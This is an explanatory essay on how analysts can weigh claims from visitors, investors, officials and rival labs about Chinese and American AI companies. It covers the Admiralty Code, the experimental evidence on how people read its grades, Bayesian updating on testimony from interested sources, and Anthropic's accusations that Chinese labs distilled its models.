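# How to weigh what intermediaries say about foreign AI labs and regulators

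## Who carries news about foreign AI labs and regulators, and why do analysts depend on them?

Intermediaries are people and organisations that carry information about AI in one country to an audience in another. They include researchers who visit foreign labs, translators, organisers of expert meetings, think-tank analysts, investors, chip suppliers, former employees, competitors, and officials who speak to reporters anonymously. Legislators who set export controls and researchers who study whether a rival country would keep a safety agreement both rely on them. Most documented cases concern Western readers and Chinese companies, but Chinese readers have much the same difficulty learning about American ones.

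DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, makes some of China's strongest AI models. In 2026, for example, The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cited two people who said that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering chips for training models as early as the fourth quarter of that year. Training is the computing-heavy work of making a new model, while inference is running a finished one. The United States restricts sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, so a good Huawei substitute would make those restrictions less effective.

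Different people know different things about Liang's forecast. Everyone in the room knows whether he made it, but only he knows whether he believes it, and a few managers at Huawei and DeepSeek know what Huawei has promised. When he spoke, nobody knew whether the chips would arrive on time, because that depended on factories. A source's access is what they could see or hear first-hand, and the two people had access, at best, to Liang's words. They passed on testimony, which is a claim the audience can believe only on the speaker's word. The claim's provenance is the chain of people and documents through which it reached the reader, here from Huawei to Liang, then to his investors, then to the two people, and finally to a reporter.

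Details get lost in chains like this. *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), from the business outlet Jiemian (界面新闻), put DeepSeek's first outside funding round at more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), with some 20 billion from Liang and 10 billion from the internet company Tencent. According to *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026), from Taiwan's TechNews (科技新報), Liang also told investors that DeepSeek's computing power could support only models on the order of ten billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That can't be right as it stands, because in April DeepSeek had released V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips*. Liang may have meant the parameters such a model uses at any one moment, a small fraction of the total, or somebody may have misheard.

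In November the Shanghai paper STAR Market Daily cited "multiple industry sources" for a similar story, that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) carried the story in English. This might be confirmation from inside Huawei, or it might equally be the investors' talk repeated. A reader can't tell which from the phrase "industry sources".

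Three questions apply to any source, including Liang and his investors: could they know, would they report it honestly, and did they understand what they saw? Liang could know what Huawei had promised him and would certainly understand it, but he was talking to people whose money he wanted or already had. An investor who repeated his remark might be honest and still confuse training chips with inference chips. Analysts benefit from keeping these questions separate because they can easily mistake a good answer to one for a good answer to all three.

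### The kinds of intermediary

Visiting researchers see who works at a lab, how they talk and which tools they have open. Nathan Lambert, an American who builds open models, toured Chinese labs in spring 2026. He reported in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that most developers he met were obsessed with Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, despite a nominal ban on it in China. Visitors can't see what happens after they leave, and they can also misunderstand what they do see. Lambert first attributed his hosts' reluctance to discuss social questions to humility, then corrected himself on 7 May, adding that they had grown up in a system that does not encourage such debate. Matt White wrote in *Eight Days in China* that everything he described came from direct meetings, but he still relied on the founders he met for whether what they told him was true.

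Bilingual newsletter writers read what companies and ministries publish in Chinese, most of which no foreign reader would find. They often never enter a lab. Zhou (2026), in *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia*, translated a summary of a talk between Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, and newly hired graduates. Guo told them that Huawei's goal in computing was to become Nvidia, and that its main advantage was not having its own large models. Huawei released the summary through its own online community, so although it reads like an overheard conversation, Zhou could see only what the company chose to release.

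Organisers of unofficial expert dialogues hear what people say in private. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that began in 2023, brings together senior scientists such as the Canadian Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The organisers of such meetings learn how scientists on each side reason and where they might compromise, but they learn less about companies. Alex Colville, a British analyst who was on the same tour as Lambert, asked in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* how representative Yao and other senior academics are of the businesses driving the technology. Researchers at several labs had told him that they worried about the practical faults of current models, not about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most work. Organisers also have a reason to be tactful, because they need both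 sides to come back the next year.

Think-tank analysts draw on both documents and conversations, and they don't always make clear which claims come from which. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, states that DeepSeek is now partially state-owned and, two sentences later, that it intends to go on publishing its models. A shareholding normally leaves a record in a company register but an intention does not, so a reader who gives both statements the same weight is trusting the analysts' contacts far more for the second.

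Investors see accounts and hear founders' forecasts, and they gain when others believe those forecasts. Tencent is unusual because it owns part of DeepSeek and also sells its own models. Chip suppliers often see models before release, because AI developers usually give them early copies so that the software runs well on their chips. Nvidia's engineers used to work closely with DeepSeek, but Firstpost reported that before releasing V4, DeepSeek instead gave Huawei and other domestic suppliers a head start of several weeks. An American supplier that could once have described DeepSeek's next model to American officials presumably now knows much less, while Huawei knows more. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* cites two people who said the companies are designing future chips together. Huawei also profits from reports that its chips are good enough.

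Employees who return home carry knowledge the other way. Yao Shunyu (no relation to Andrew Yao) left OpenAI, and Tencent made him its chief AI scientist in December 2025. Someone who has worked at an American lab every day knows how it runs its research better than any visitor could. But confidentiality duties limit what former employees may repeat, and because the field changes a lot in a year, their knowledge soon goes out of date once they leave.

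Competing labs are sources too. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese labs of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Anthropic can search its own servers for suspicious accounts better than any outsider can, but it cannot see what happens to the answers afterwards, and it competes with the companies it accused. Tom's Hardware reported that by April a White House office had published a memo alleging "industrial-scale campaigns", and embassy staff had received a diplomatic cable with instructions to raise the matter abroad. Readers should check how much of what the White House and the diplomats wrote came from Anthropic before counting them as separate accusers.

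Unnamed officials may know things that nobody outside government does, but they can rarely show it. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, but declined to say how the government had found out. The official may have had excellent access, but readers had no way to judge it.

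### Why first-hand knowledge is scarce

Language is the oldest obstacle for analysts following foreign AI labs and regulators. Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025) warned in *China x AI Reference list* that machine translation cannot convey the significance of a particular word in an official text, and that Beijing's own English versions sometimes differ from the Chinese in meaningful ways. Translation software has improved since, which makes the texts easier to read, but understanding why an official preferred one set phrase to another still takes background knowledge. The list also gives a fair idea of how much English readers depend on intermediaries, because it repeatedly refers them to the same two sources on Chinese rules, standards and safety testing, the Beijing organisation Concordia AI and Jeffrey Ding's newsletter *ChinAI*.

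Confidentiality adds to this, because labs guard their methods and people who talk to outsiders mostly do so in private. Kevin Xu, who was also on the spring tour, presented his findings in Interconnected's *ChinAI mood April 26 May 4 2026* (2026) as composite observations, without naming any lab. This protects the people he spoke to, but it also means that nobody else can check the observations with the labs concerned.

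Public sources on China have meanwhile narrowed, as Jonah Victor described in *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024), published in the CIA's professional journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. In 2023 foreign subscribers lost some or all of their access to China National Knowledge Infrastructure, an archive of thousands of academic journals, theses and yearbooks. Some access came back in 2024, but certain journals related to national security stayed closed. Beijing also limited foreign use of Wind, a database with company registry information. From 2021 Chinese courts put only a fraction of their rulings online. Victor cited a count by MERICS, a Berlin think tank, that ministries published 88 percent of top-level policy documents in 2015 and 68 percent in 2022. The documents they withheld included the five-year plan for science and innovation.

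Much of this stems from two Chinese laws. Victor traced the closing of databases to the 2021 data security law, after which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, directed data providers to restrict foreigners' access to company registrations, patents, procurement documents and journals. A revised anti-espionage law, in force since July 2023, extended the offence of espionage beyond state secrets to other documents and data related to "national security and interests", a phrase broad enough that an ordinary interview can feel risky. That year, police questioned staff at an American consulting firm and detained staff at an American due-diligence firm.

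Travel to China fell as well. Only 700 American students went there in 2023, down from about 15,000 a year in the early 2010s, and the *New York Times* had two correspondents there by 2024, down from twelve in 2008. Victor acknowledged that the US government was partly responsible, because it limited Chinese state journalists and ran investigations that frightened researchers in both countries. He had been a senior China analyst at the Defense Department and was arguing for more government money for exchanges. Still, he took most of his figures from named outside sources, and he admitted that the period he used for comparison, the 2000s and early 2010s, was unusually open.

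In 2026 China extended its travel limits to AI researchers specifically. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May, citing unnamed people, that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad. Some have had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. By late September the approval rule also covered the spouses and children of certain executives, according to a Bloomberg account retold in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Those reports rest on anonymous testimony, but published rules that took effect on 15 September also let the State Council, China's cabinet, bar people from leaving if they endanger "industrial or technological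 security", as AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported. Foreigners who want to meet DeepSeek's engineers increasingly have to visit them as guests.

Chinese AI is nevertheless easier to study from abroad than Chinese politics, because Chinese labs publish so much. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) notes that Western observers usually rely on technical papers, news reports and posts on X. It uses job advertisements instead, since a lab has to tell applicants which skills it lacks. A Chinese analyst of OpenAI or Anthropic has roughly the opposite problem, because American court records, filings and newspapers are easy to consult but the companies keep their leading models on their own servers.

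Chinese researchers also depend on intermediaries. After questioning one lab's staff for nearly two hours, Xu's party told them roughly how many GPUs (the chips used for AI) OpenAI has for each researcher. The staff were astonished, according to Interconnected. The visitors did not work at OpenAI and Xu gave no source for the figure, so people at a leading Chinese lab accepted a striking fact about their main competitor from visiting foreign writers. In September, Eric Xu of Huawei, which sells the chips Chinese labs would build with, relied on American accounts more publicly. According to Stan (2026), in *'Speed up their pace'*, he argued that Chinese labs cannot yet perceive the risks that American labs report, and should therefore build faster.

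### Five kinds of claim

How much this matters depends on what the source is claiming. Claims about what a model can do are the easiest to check. In August 2026 the developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Alibaba's small model Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on an independent index, one point behind a DeepSeek model about sixty times its size. Anyone who doubts this can run the model and test it without relying on an insider.

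Hardware claims concern which chips a lab has and how it uses them. These are physical facts, but the lab controls access to the hardware. An analyst pointed out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that DeepSeek named its training chips in the paper on V3, the previous model, but not in the V4 report. Published accounts of which chips were used contradict each other.

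Claims about internal practice are even harder to check. Some labs told Xu's party that they use three GPUs for research for every one they use for pre-training (the first, broadest stage of training) and one for post-training. Others said research takes about half of their GPUs. Only staff could confirm either figure, though papers and job postings can make it more or less plausible.

A further problem with reports of plans, such as training V5 on Ascend chips, is that a plan can change even if the report was accurate. If DeepSeek ends up using Nvidia chips, the sources may have been wrong, or Huawei may have delivered late and Liang may have changed his mind. Waiting to see what happens is only a weak test of such reports, and the result often comes too late for whoever had to decide.

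Official intentions are the hardest to check. Colville heard in a single late-night conversation that the CAC was taking a fairly hands-off approach to AI companies, and he passed it on, adding "if this is true". The officials may disagree among themselves or be undecided. Victor found that Chinese academics and think-tank researchers have less insight into their leaders' thinking than they once did, because a smaller circle now makes the decisions. Published rules and enforcement cases give some indirect evidence of what that circle wants. Chinese analysts face a similar problem when they try to work out whether Washington will tighten its chip controls, although they have more leaks to read.

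## How do intelligence services grade sources, and do the grades work?

Intelligence services have long had to compare reports from people they can't name. Many use the Admiralty Code, a grading system that the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted. The officer who handles a report gives it a letter for source reliability (how far the source can be trusted in general) and a number for information credibility (how likely this particular claim is to be true). The analyst who later uses the report is often someone else, who may know nothing about the source beyond that letter and number.

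*Current Approaches to Automated Information Evaluation*, by Ulicny, Matheus and colleagues, gives the definitions in the NATO standard, STANAG 2022. In the table below, "target" means the person or organisation that the service is watching.

| Grade | Label | When an officer should give it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | The service has tried the source and can depend on it |
| B | Usually reliable | The source has served well before, but some doubt remains in particular cases |
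| C | Fairly reliable | The service has used the source occasionally and has some confidence in it |
| D | Not usually reliable | The source has been unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | The source's record deserves no confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | The service has never used the source |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | The report certainly has a different origin from what the service already holds on the subject |
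| 2 | Probably true | Earlier reports make the claim likely, but nobody can guarantee that the sources are independent |
| 3 | Possibly true | There is too little confirmation, but the claim fits the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | The claim tends to conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | The claim contradicts earlier reports or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
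| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | The service has nothing to compare the claim with |

F and 6 mean the officer doesn't know, so F is not a worse grade than E. Officers are supposed to judge the letter and the number separately, because a trusted source can pass on a false rumour (A5) and a habitual liar can say something that other evidence confirms (E1). Where possible, they should also grade each claim in a report rather than the report as a whole.

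The separation rule is hard to follow because a source's track record is evidence for its claims. If a source is right nine times out of ten, an honest estimate of whether its next claim is true has to take that into account. The rule makes sense only if the number measures how well the claim fits the other evidence. But labels such as "probably true" sound like overall judgments of whether the claim is true. An analyst who receives a report marked A5 can't tell whether the officer found it improbable before or after considering the source.

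### Grading a first-time source

Suppose an analyst in Beijing who follows American AI labs hears from a new source, an engineer at a company that runs data centres in Texas. The engineer says that a lab renting space there stopped a large training run in early March because of faulty networking equipment, and that the lab's next model will therefore come out three months late. She works in the building and saw the machines idle.

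Her letter is F, because the analyst has never used her before. An anonymous social media account would get the same letter, even though she was in the room and the account's owner may never have been to Texas. The letters reflect a source's record but not their access, and her access is the reason to listen to her. Ulicny and colleagues call it unreasonable to give every new source an F, because this treats them all as equally suspicious when most people are comfortable estimating reliability indirectly. They also point out that the system assumes a fairly small set of familiar sources. Analysts of foreign AI rarely have one, because many of their best sources visited a lab once or left one last year.

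The number depends on which claim the analyst is grading. Training runs do break down, so the stoppage fits what is known about labs and gets a 3. If this lab has released every model on time, the delay conflicts with its record and gets a 4. The analyst then files the report as F3 for the stoppage and F4 for the delay.

An F3 grade doesn't reflect what the engineer might gain. If her employer and the lab are arguing over who should pay for the outage, she has a reason to blame the lab's equipment. The code doesn't grade motive, except where past motives have contributed to a bad record. This is a weakness even for sources graded A, who may have earned that grade on subjects where they had nothing to gain.

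The letters also don't distinguish between subjects. If the engineer reports for a year and is right about every outage, she will deserve a B, and that B will also appear on her guesses about the lab's release dates. Nor do the letters account for how difficult a report was to get right. In an example from Ulicny and colleagues, one source correctly reports that a man is in a café and another that an army is preparing to invade, and on those records the two would count as equally reliable. If a source is always right about launch dates a week ahead, when dozens of people know the dates, that is very little evidence that the source can report on a secret chip purchase.

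A different problem with the numbers is that surprising reports get worse grades. If a lab that had always published its models decided to stop, the first accurate report would get a 4 or a 5. That grade may be fair, since most reports of sudden reversals are wrong, but an analyst who reads only reports graded 3 or better will be among the last to hear of a change. The grade also depends on what the officer has already read. A colleague in Shanghai who had seen two other accounts of networking faults might give the engineer's story a 2.

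### Whether people keep the two grades apart

The first evidence came from an American army field exercise. Baker, McKendry and Mace studied the grades on its reports in 1968, and *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarised their findings. Fewer than half of the reports had any grades. Of those that did, 87 percent had a letter and a number in the same position on their scales (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74 percent were B2.

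The number added little information, since a reader who saw only the letter could have guessed the number almost nine times out of ten. And when three quarters of graded reports are B2, the grade doesn't help much in choosing between them. The officers may still have followed the rule. Reliable sources tend to supply true reports, so even careful, separate judgments would often match.

In a follow-up, Baker and Mace asked officers on an intelligence course to grade reports for which the instructors had model answers. Their grades differed from the model answers about 15 percent of the time for the source and 49 percent for the information. A flow chart of simple questions to guide the grading made no difference. The source may have been easier to grade because its record is a matter of fact, whereas the credibility of a claim depends on what else the grader believes.

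Samet tested 49 army captains who were close to finishing a career course for intelligence officers, in two sessions a fortnight apart. He dropped 12 because their answers were incoherent, which left 37. In one task, the captains read a report's letter grade and estimated how likely it was to have each number grade, then did the reverse. About a quarter of the 37 treated the scales as independent, expecting the same spread of numbers whatever the letter. The rest expected the two grades to be closely related.

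The captains also compared 100 pairs of reports with different grades, choosing the report more likely to be true in each pair, and estimated the probability that a report with a particular grade was true. The number influenced their judgments much more than the letter did. Each captain was fairly consistent when repeating the same task, but different captains gave very different probabilities for the same grade, which is a serious fault in a code meant to convey one person's judgment to another. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) reviews Samet's results and notes that in about a third of cases the captains' choices between reports did not clearly agree with the probabilities they had given.

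The captains in Samet's study were students, and 16 of the 37 had never used the scales before the course. They averaged 64 percent on a fill-in-the-blanks test of the definitions. More practice might have helped them remember the labels, but it is not clear that it would have helped them agree on how probable "possibly true" is.

### What happens when the grades conflict

David Mandel, a Canadian defence researcher, led SAS-114, a NATO research group on how analysts assess and communicate uncertainty. In 2023, he published two small experiments with Irwin, Dhami and Budescu in which a total of 57 intelligence analysts saw combinations of grades and estimated the probability that the information was accurate. Some combinations appeared twice, and the analysts' two estimates differed more when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1, than when they agreed, as in A1 or E5. This suggested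 that analysts were unsure how to combine conflicting grades.

Kelly, Budescu, Dhami and Mandel then tested the same idea on a larger scale with 74 analysts, 52 Canadian and 22 British, and later with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each participant saw six combinations. The letter and number agreed fully in two (A1 and E5), conflicted as much as possible in two (A5 and E1), and fell in between in the other two, such as A3 and C1. Participants rated each combination from 0 to 100 for accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and how likely they were to use it, giving every rating except trustworthiness twice.

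The basic result supports the code. Analysts and the public both gave higher ratings when the letter or the number was better, so people use both characters. A good number also raised the ratings more when the source was reliable.

When the grades conflicted, analysts rated A5, an improbable claim from an excellent source, as more trustworthy than E1, a confirmed claim from a bad one, but they rated E1 as slightly more likely to be accurate. The public also rated A5 as more trustworthy but showed no clear preference on accuracy. An editor or official who asks whether a report about a foreign lab is trustworthy may therefore get an answer about the person who supplied it. Asking how likely the claim is to be true is safer, especially since accuracy ratings were the most consistent predictor of whether participants would use the information.

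The earlier finding about inconsistency did not replicate. Both groups were most consistent on the in-between combinations, and analysts were least consistent when the grades agreed fully, the opposite of what the 2023 experiments had suggested. Kelly and colleagues attributed the difference to the scoring. The older formula tended to give low error scores to pairs of answers near 0 or 100, where people put A1 and E5, while their own gave such answers slightly high ones. When they applied the new formula to the 2023 data, the original effect disappeared there too. They then compared C3 with the two conflicting grades, because people place all three near the middle of the scale. Conflict made answers less consistent in one comparison but not clearly in the other, so it is still uncertain whether conflicting grades confuse readers.

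Participants in these experiments saw codes with no report attached, so the results may not carry over to an analyst who knows the subject. More importantly, neither Samet nor Kelly and colleagues checked whether reports with better grades turned out to be true more often. Their experiments show how people interpret the codes, but not how often a report graded B2 is true, which is what an analyst would most like to know.

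### The case for a number

Irwin and Mandel argued in 2019 that the grades hide personal judgment behind an official-looking scale. They proposed that evaluators instead state a numerical probability that the information is accurate and revise it as new evidence comes in. They also wanted collectors and analysts to talk to each other more, and offered questions for evaluators to ask themselves in place of a fixed scale.

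Samet had already suggested a single figure for each report's chance of being true, based on everything known, including the source's measured record. Two years earlier, *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence* (Brown and Shuford, 1973) had listed the advantages of numbers. They are more precise and shorter than words, they suit charts and tables, they direct attention to events that somebody can confirm, and they can be scored. Scoring is probably the most important of these, and it can't be done with a phrase like "fairly reliable". If an analyst gives 100 claims a 70 percent chance and only 40 prove true, the analyst is overconfident and can learn from it.

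Many analysts nevertheless prefer words to numbers. Dhami (2018) writes in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* that people may find language easier and more natural, and that it lets them show that their own judgment is uncertain. In a study Dhami cites, Canadian analysts found it hard to calculate a figure when the uncertainty came from missing knowledge, and worried that numbers would mislead readers. That worry is reasonable for many claims about foreign labs. An analyst who gives a 63 percent chance that a regulator will tighten a rule probably can't justify such a precise figure. Rounding to the nearest 10 percent, or giving a range, would meet much of this objection.

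Defenders of the code reply that it is quick and discreet. The newsletter pangearesearch, in *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, points out that the evaluation fits in two characters. An officer can grade a report in seconds, and allied services that speak different languages can read the result. The code also protects the source, since a grade of B2 can circulate widely without revealing where the source works. These are good reasons not to attach a paragraph about the source to every report, but they aren't reasons to avoid numbers, because "70%" is just as short and discreet.

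A better argument for the code is that it separates two reasons for doubt. A report marked 40 percent may come from a dubious source with a plausible story (E3) or from a good source with a strange one (B4). An analyst who knows the source, or who has just seen a document that makes the story less strange, can correct the letter or number in the code but can't tell which part of the 40 percent to change. The analyst also risks counting evidence twice. If the officer's 40 percent already reflects a news article the analyst has read, the analyst should not adjust for it again. A likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the report is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false, avoids this problem because it describes only what the report adds.

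### What American analysts must write about sources

American agencies address some of the code's gaps by requiring a description of the source in words. After the failures over Iraq's supposed weapons, when the agencies relied on an informant code-named Curveball, Congress called for common standards of analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set out those standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 and put the detailed rules on sources in Directive 206.

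Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of the sources behind a judgment. It lists factors such as a source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and the possibility of deliberate deception. The Texas engineer's F3 left out access, motivation and expertise. The directive also requires analysts to distinguish what sources reported from what they themselves assumed or concluded, and to express likelihood in set phrases with numerical ranges, such as "likely" for 55 to 80 percent.

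Directive 206 covers how analysts show this in writing. They cite the reports they used and add source descriptors, which are short notes on whatever affects a source's quality. They can also write a source summary statement, which gives the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence as a whole and identifies the sources that matter most to the conclusion. A reader can then see when a confident judgment about a foreign lab depends on one former employee.

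It is difficult to measure how well analysts follow these rules. ODNI has a rating scale for scoring finished reports against the standards, but van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, questioned its reliability, its validity and how to calculate an overall score. Kelly and colleagues criticised ODNI's advice that analysts should assess probability and confidence independently. An analyst who puts an event at 99 percent leaves almost no room for doubt, so adding "low confidence" makes little sense. The Admiralty Code has much the same problem, because its rules separate two judgments that depend on each other.

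### Describing "a person familiar with the matter"

News reports on AI labs often attribute a claim to "a person familiar with the matter". In the invented Texas case, the phrase would fit the engineer, her manager, an employee of a rival lab, or a friend who heard the story at dinner. A useful description has to cover the source's access, record and motive, and the route by which the claim arrived. For the engineer it might read:

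> The source is an engineer at the company that runs the data centre. She saw the lab's machines idle on several days in early March and heard from colleagues that networking equipment had failed. She does not attend the lab's planning meetings, and she inferred the three-month delay herself. She has not reported to us before. Her employer is in dispute with the lab over the cost of the outage and would benefit if the lab's equipment were at fault. She gave our analyst this account by telephone on 12 March and supplied no documents. A trade website carried the same story on 14 March, and she may be its source.

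The description takes about a minute to read and changes how an analyst would use the report, because it separates one story into three claims with different support. She saw the idle machines herself. She heard about the cause from others, and her employer has money at stake in it. She guessed the delay. An analyst might put the chances that these claims are true at 90, 60 and 30 percent. These are personal estimates, but colleagues can argue with them, and the lab's next release will help to show whether the estimate for the delay was sensible. The sentence about the website keeps later readers from treating the site as confirmation.

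A description this full would also identify her to anyone who knew the building. For wider circulation, the analyst could call her "someone whose work gives them access to the data centre", leave out the dates, and say only that the source's employer has a financial interest in who takes the blame. The report should still say that her access is limited, and how, and that there is a motive, because readers who don't know this will trust it too much. If even those details would expose her, the analyst can circulate the claim with a low probability and no description of the source, or withhold it.

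Readers of other people's reporting can go through the same four points, though they will often have little to write down. Two people told The Information about Liang Wenfeng's forecast of Huawei chip deliveries. A reader can roughly work out their access and the route the information took, but not their track record or motive. An analyst who passes the story on should say that the track record and motive are unknown, because a colleague who sees only the forecast may assume that somebody has checked them.

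## How far should one report from an interested source move a belief?

An interest is anything a source gains or loses by being believed, such as money, a policy, a career or future access. Almost everyone who knows much about a foreign AI lab has one, so an analyst who rejected every interested source would have very few left. A more useful test is whether the source would have made the same claim if it were false.

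Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, turns this question into arithmetic. Let H be the claim and E the event that this source makes this report. Then:

> P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E)
>
> P(not H given E) = P(not H) × P(E given not H) ÷ P(E)

P(E), the overall chance of hearing the report, is hard to estimate. Dividing one equation by the other removes it and leaves a simple rule:

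> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are P(H) ÷ P(not H) before the report, and the posterior odds are the same fraction after it. The likelihood ratio is P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not H).

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that a lab trained its latest model entirely on domestic chips. An engineer at the chip supplier then says that it did. The analyst guesses that she would say so with probability 0.6 if it were true, since she might also keep quiet, and 0.2 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises the odds to 9 to 7 and the probability to about 56 percent. If the report came instead from the supplier's sales manager, who would say it with probability 0.5 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false, the ratio would be only 1.25 and the probability would rise to about 35 percent.

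Both sources work for the supplier and gain if people believe them. The manager's report is worth less because he would probably have made it even if it were false. An interest weakens a report exactly to the extent that it makes the source more likely to make it even when it's false. Lack of access has the same effect, since even an honest person who can't tell whether a claim is true is as likely to repeat it when it's false as when it's true.

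| Belief before the report | After a ratio of 1.25 | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 14% | 34% |
| 30% | 35% | 56% | 81% |
| 70% | 74% | 88% | 96% |

People don't naturally follow this rule. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates how probable a claim was if it carried an Admiralty grade such as A1, C3 or F3. The participants then judged whether suspects in six invented graffiti cases belonged to gangs, using a background check and graded reports from two informants. They changed their minds less than their own numbers required. The participants were not analysts, but the result is a reason to avoid discounting a source once for its poor grade and again out of general caution. The opposite mistake is to multiply the ratios of several reports from one origin.

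### When the source's reliability is uncertain

The example treated the two probabilities as known, but an analyst who has just met a source is usually unsure whether the source is reliable. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modelled this situation in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, a reliable witness always reports the truth, while an unreliable one makes the claim with a fixed probability, *a*, whether or not it is true. Before hearing the report, the analyst assigns a probability *h* to the claim and *r* to the witness being reliable.

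A witness is reliable with probability *r*, and an unreliable witness makes the claim with probability *a* whether or not it is true. If the claim is true, a reliable witness will make it and an unreliable one may, so the analyst hears it with probability *r* + *a*(1 − *r*). If it is false, only an unreliable witness would make it, so the probability is *a*(1 − *r*). Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1 + *r* ÷ [*a*(1 − *r*)].

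The analyst can also use the report to judge the witness's reliability. The probability that the witness is reliable changes from *r* to *hr* ÷ [*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*)]. It rises if *h*, the prior probability of the claim, is greater than *a*, the chance that an unreliable witness would make that claim, and falls if *h* is less than *a*.

Suppose an analyst thinks a visitor returning from a lab is 60 percent likely to be reliable (*r*), and that an unreliable visitor would make a given claim 40 percent of the time whether or not it was true (*a*). If the visitor says the lab is short of chips, which the analyst already thought 70 percent likely, belief in the shortage rises to 92 percent and trust in the visitor rises to 72 percent. If the visitor instead says the lab has secretly built its own chip factory, which the analyst thought 5 percent likely, belief in the factory rises to 20 percent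 but trust in the visitor falls to 16 percent. Trust falls because such an unlikely claim is more likely to come from someone who speaks without regard to the truth than from a reliable witness who found something extraordinary.

This penalizes honest people who report surprising news, but a second witness can raise trust in them again. If another visitor with the same starting values independently reports the factory, belief in it rises to 54 percent and trust in the first visitor recovers to 43 percent.

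In the model, a source's motive raises *a* for claims that help them and lowers it for claims that hurt them. With *r* still at 60 percent, a claim that an unreliable source would make nine times out of ten has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, while one they would make only one time in twenty has a ratio of 31. The same person's claims can therefore deserve very different weight on different subjects. Hearing a lobbyist give the expected line should also usually lower one's trust in the lobbyist slightly, even when the line is probably true.

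Most real sources are neither always right nor indifferent to the truth, and some lie in a consistent direction. But using the model at least requires an analyst to write down a value for *a*, which people tend to skip.

### The distillation accusations

When American labs accuse Chinese labs of distilling their models, they are making three claims: that people working for the Chinese labs collected the American models' answers, that the Chinese labs trained on those answers, and that China's progress depends on distillation. The American labs' word is much stronger evidence for the first claim than for the third.

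Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) said that three labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that it had matched IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and had traced accounts to specific researchers in DeepSeek's case. It also said that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms. The post included no logs, so outsiders had to take the matching on trust.

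Anthropic has reasons to want people to believe this besides competing with the labs it accused. In its post, it defended export controls on chips, which it has long supported, and complained that people wrongly take fast Chinese progress as a sign that the controls don't work. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai pointed out this link between the accusations and export controls. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba too, in a letter to two leading senators ahead of a hearing on AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). But Anthropic also had some reason not to advertise that competitors can copy its product cheaply. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how well it could defend its lead.

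Anthropic's report deserves a high likelihood ratio on whether the traffic occurred. Inventing millions of exchanges and linking them to particular researchers would have been risky, because cloud providers and other labs could have contradicted it. The choice of targets also makes the report more credible. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reported that the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had barred his researchers from distilling competitors' models, and that Anthropic had not accused the company. If Anthropic simply wanted to discredit Chinese labs, it would hardly have left out one of the largest. However, ByteDance might just have been better at hiding distillation, so its omission is helpful evidence but not decisive.

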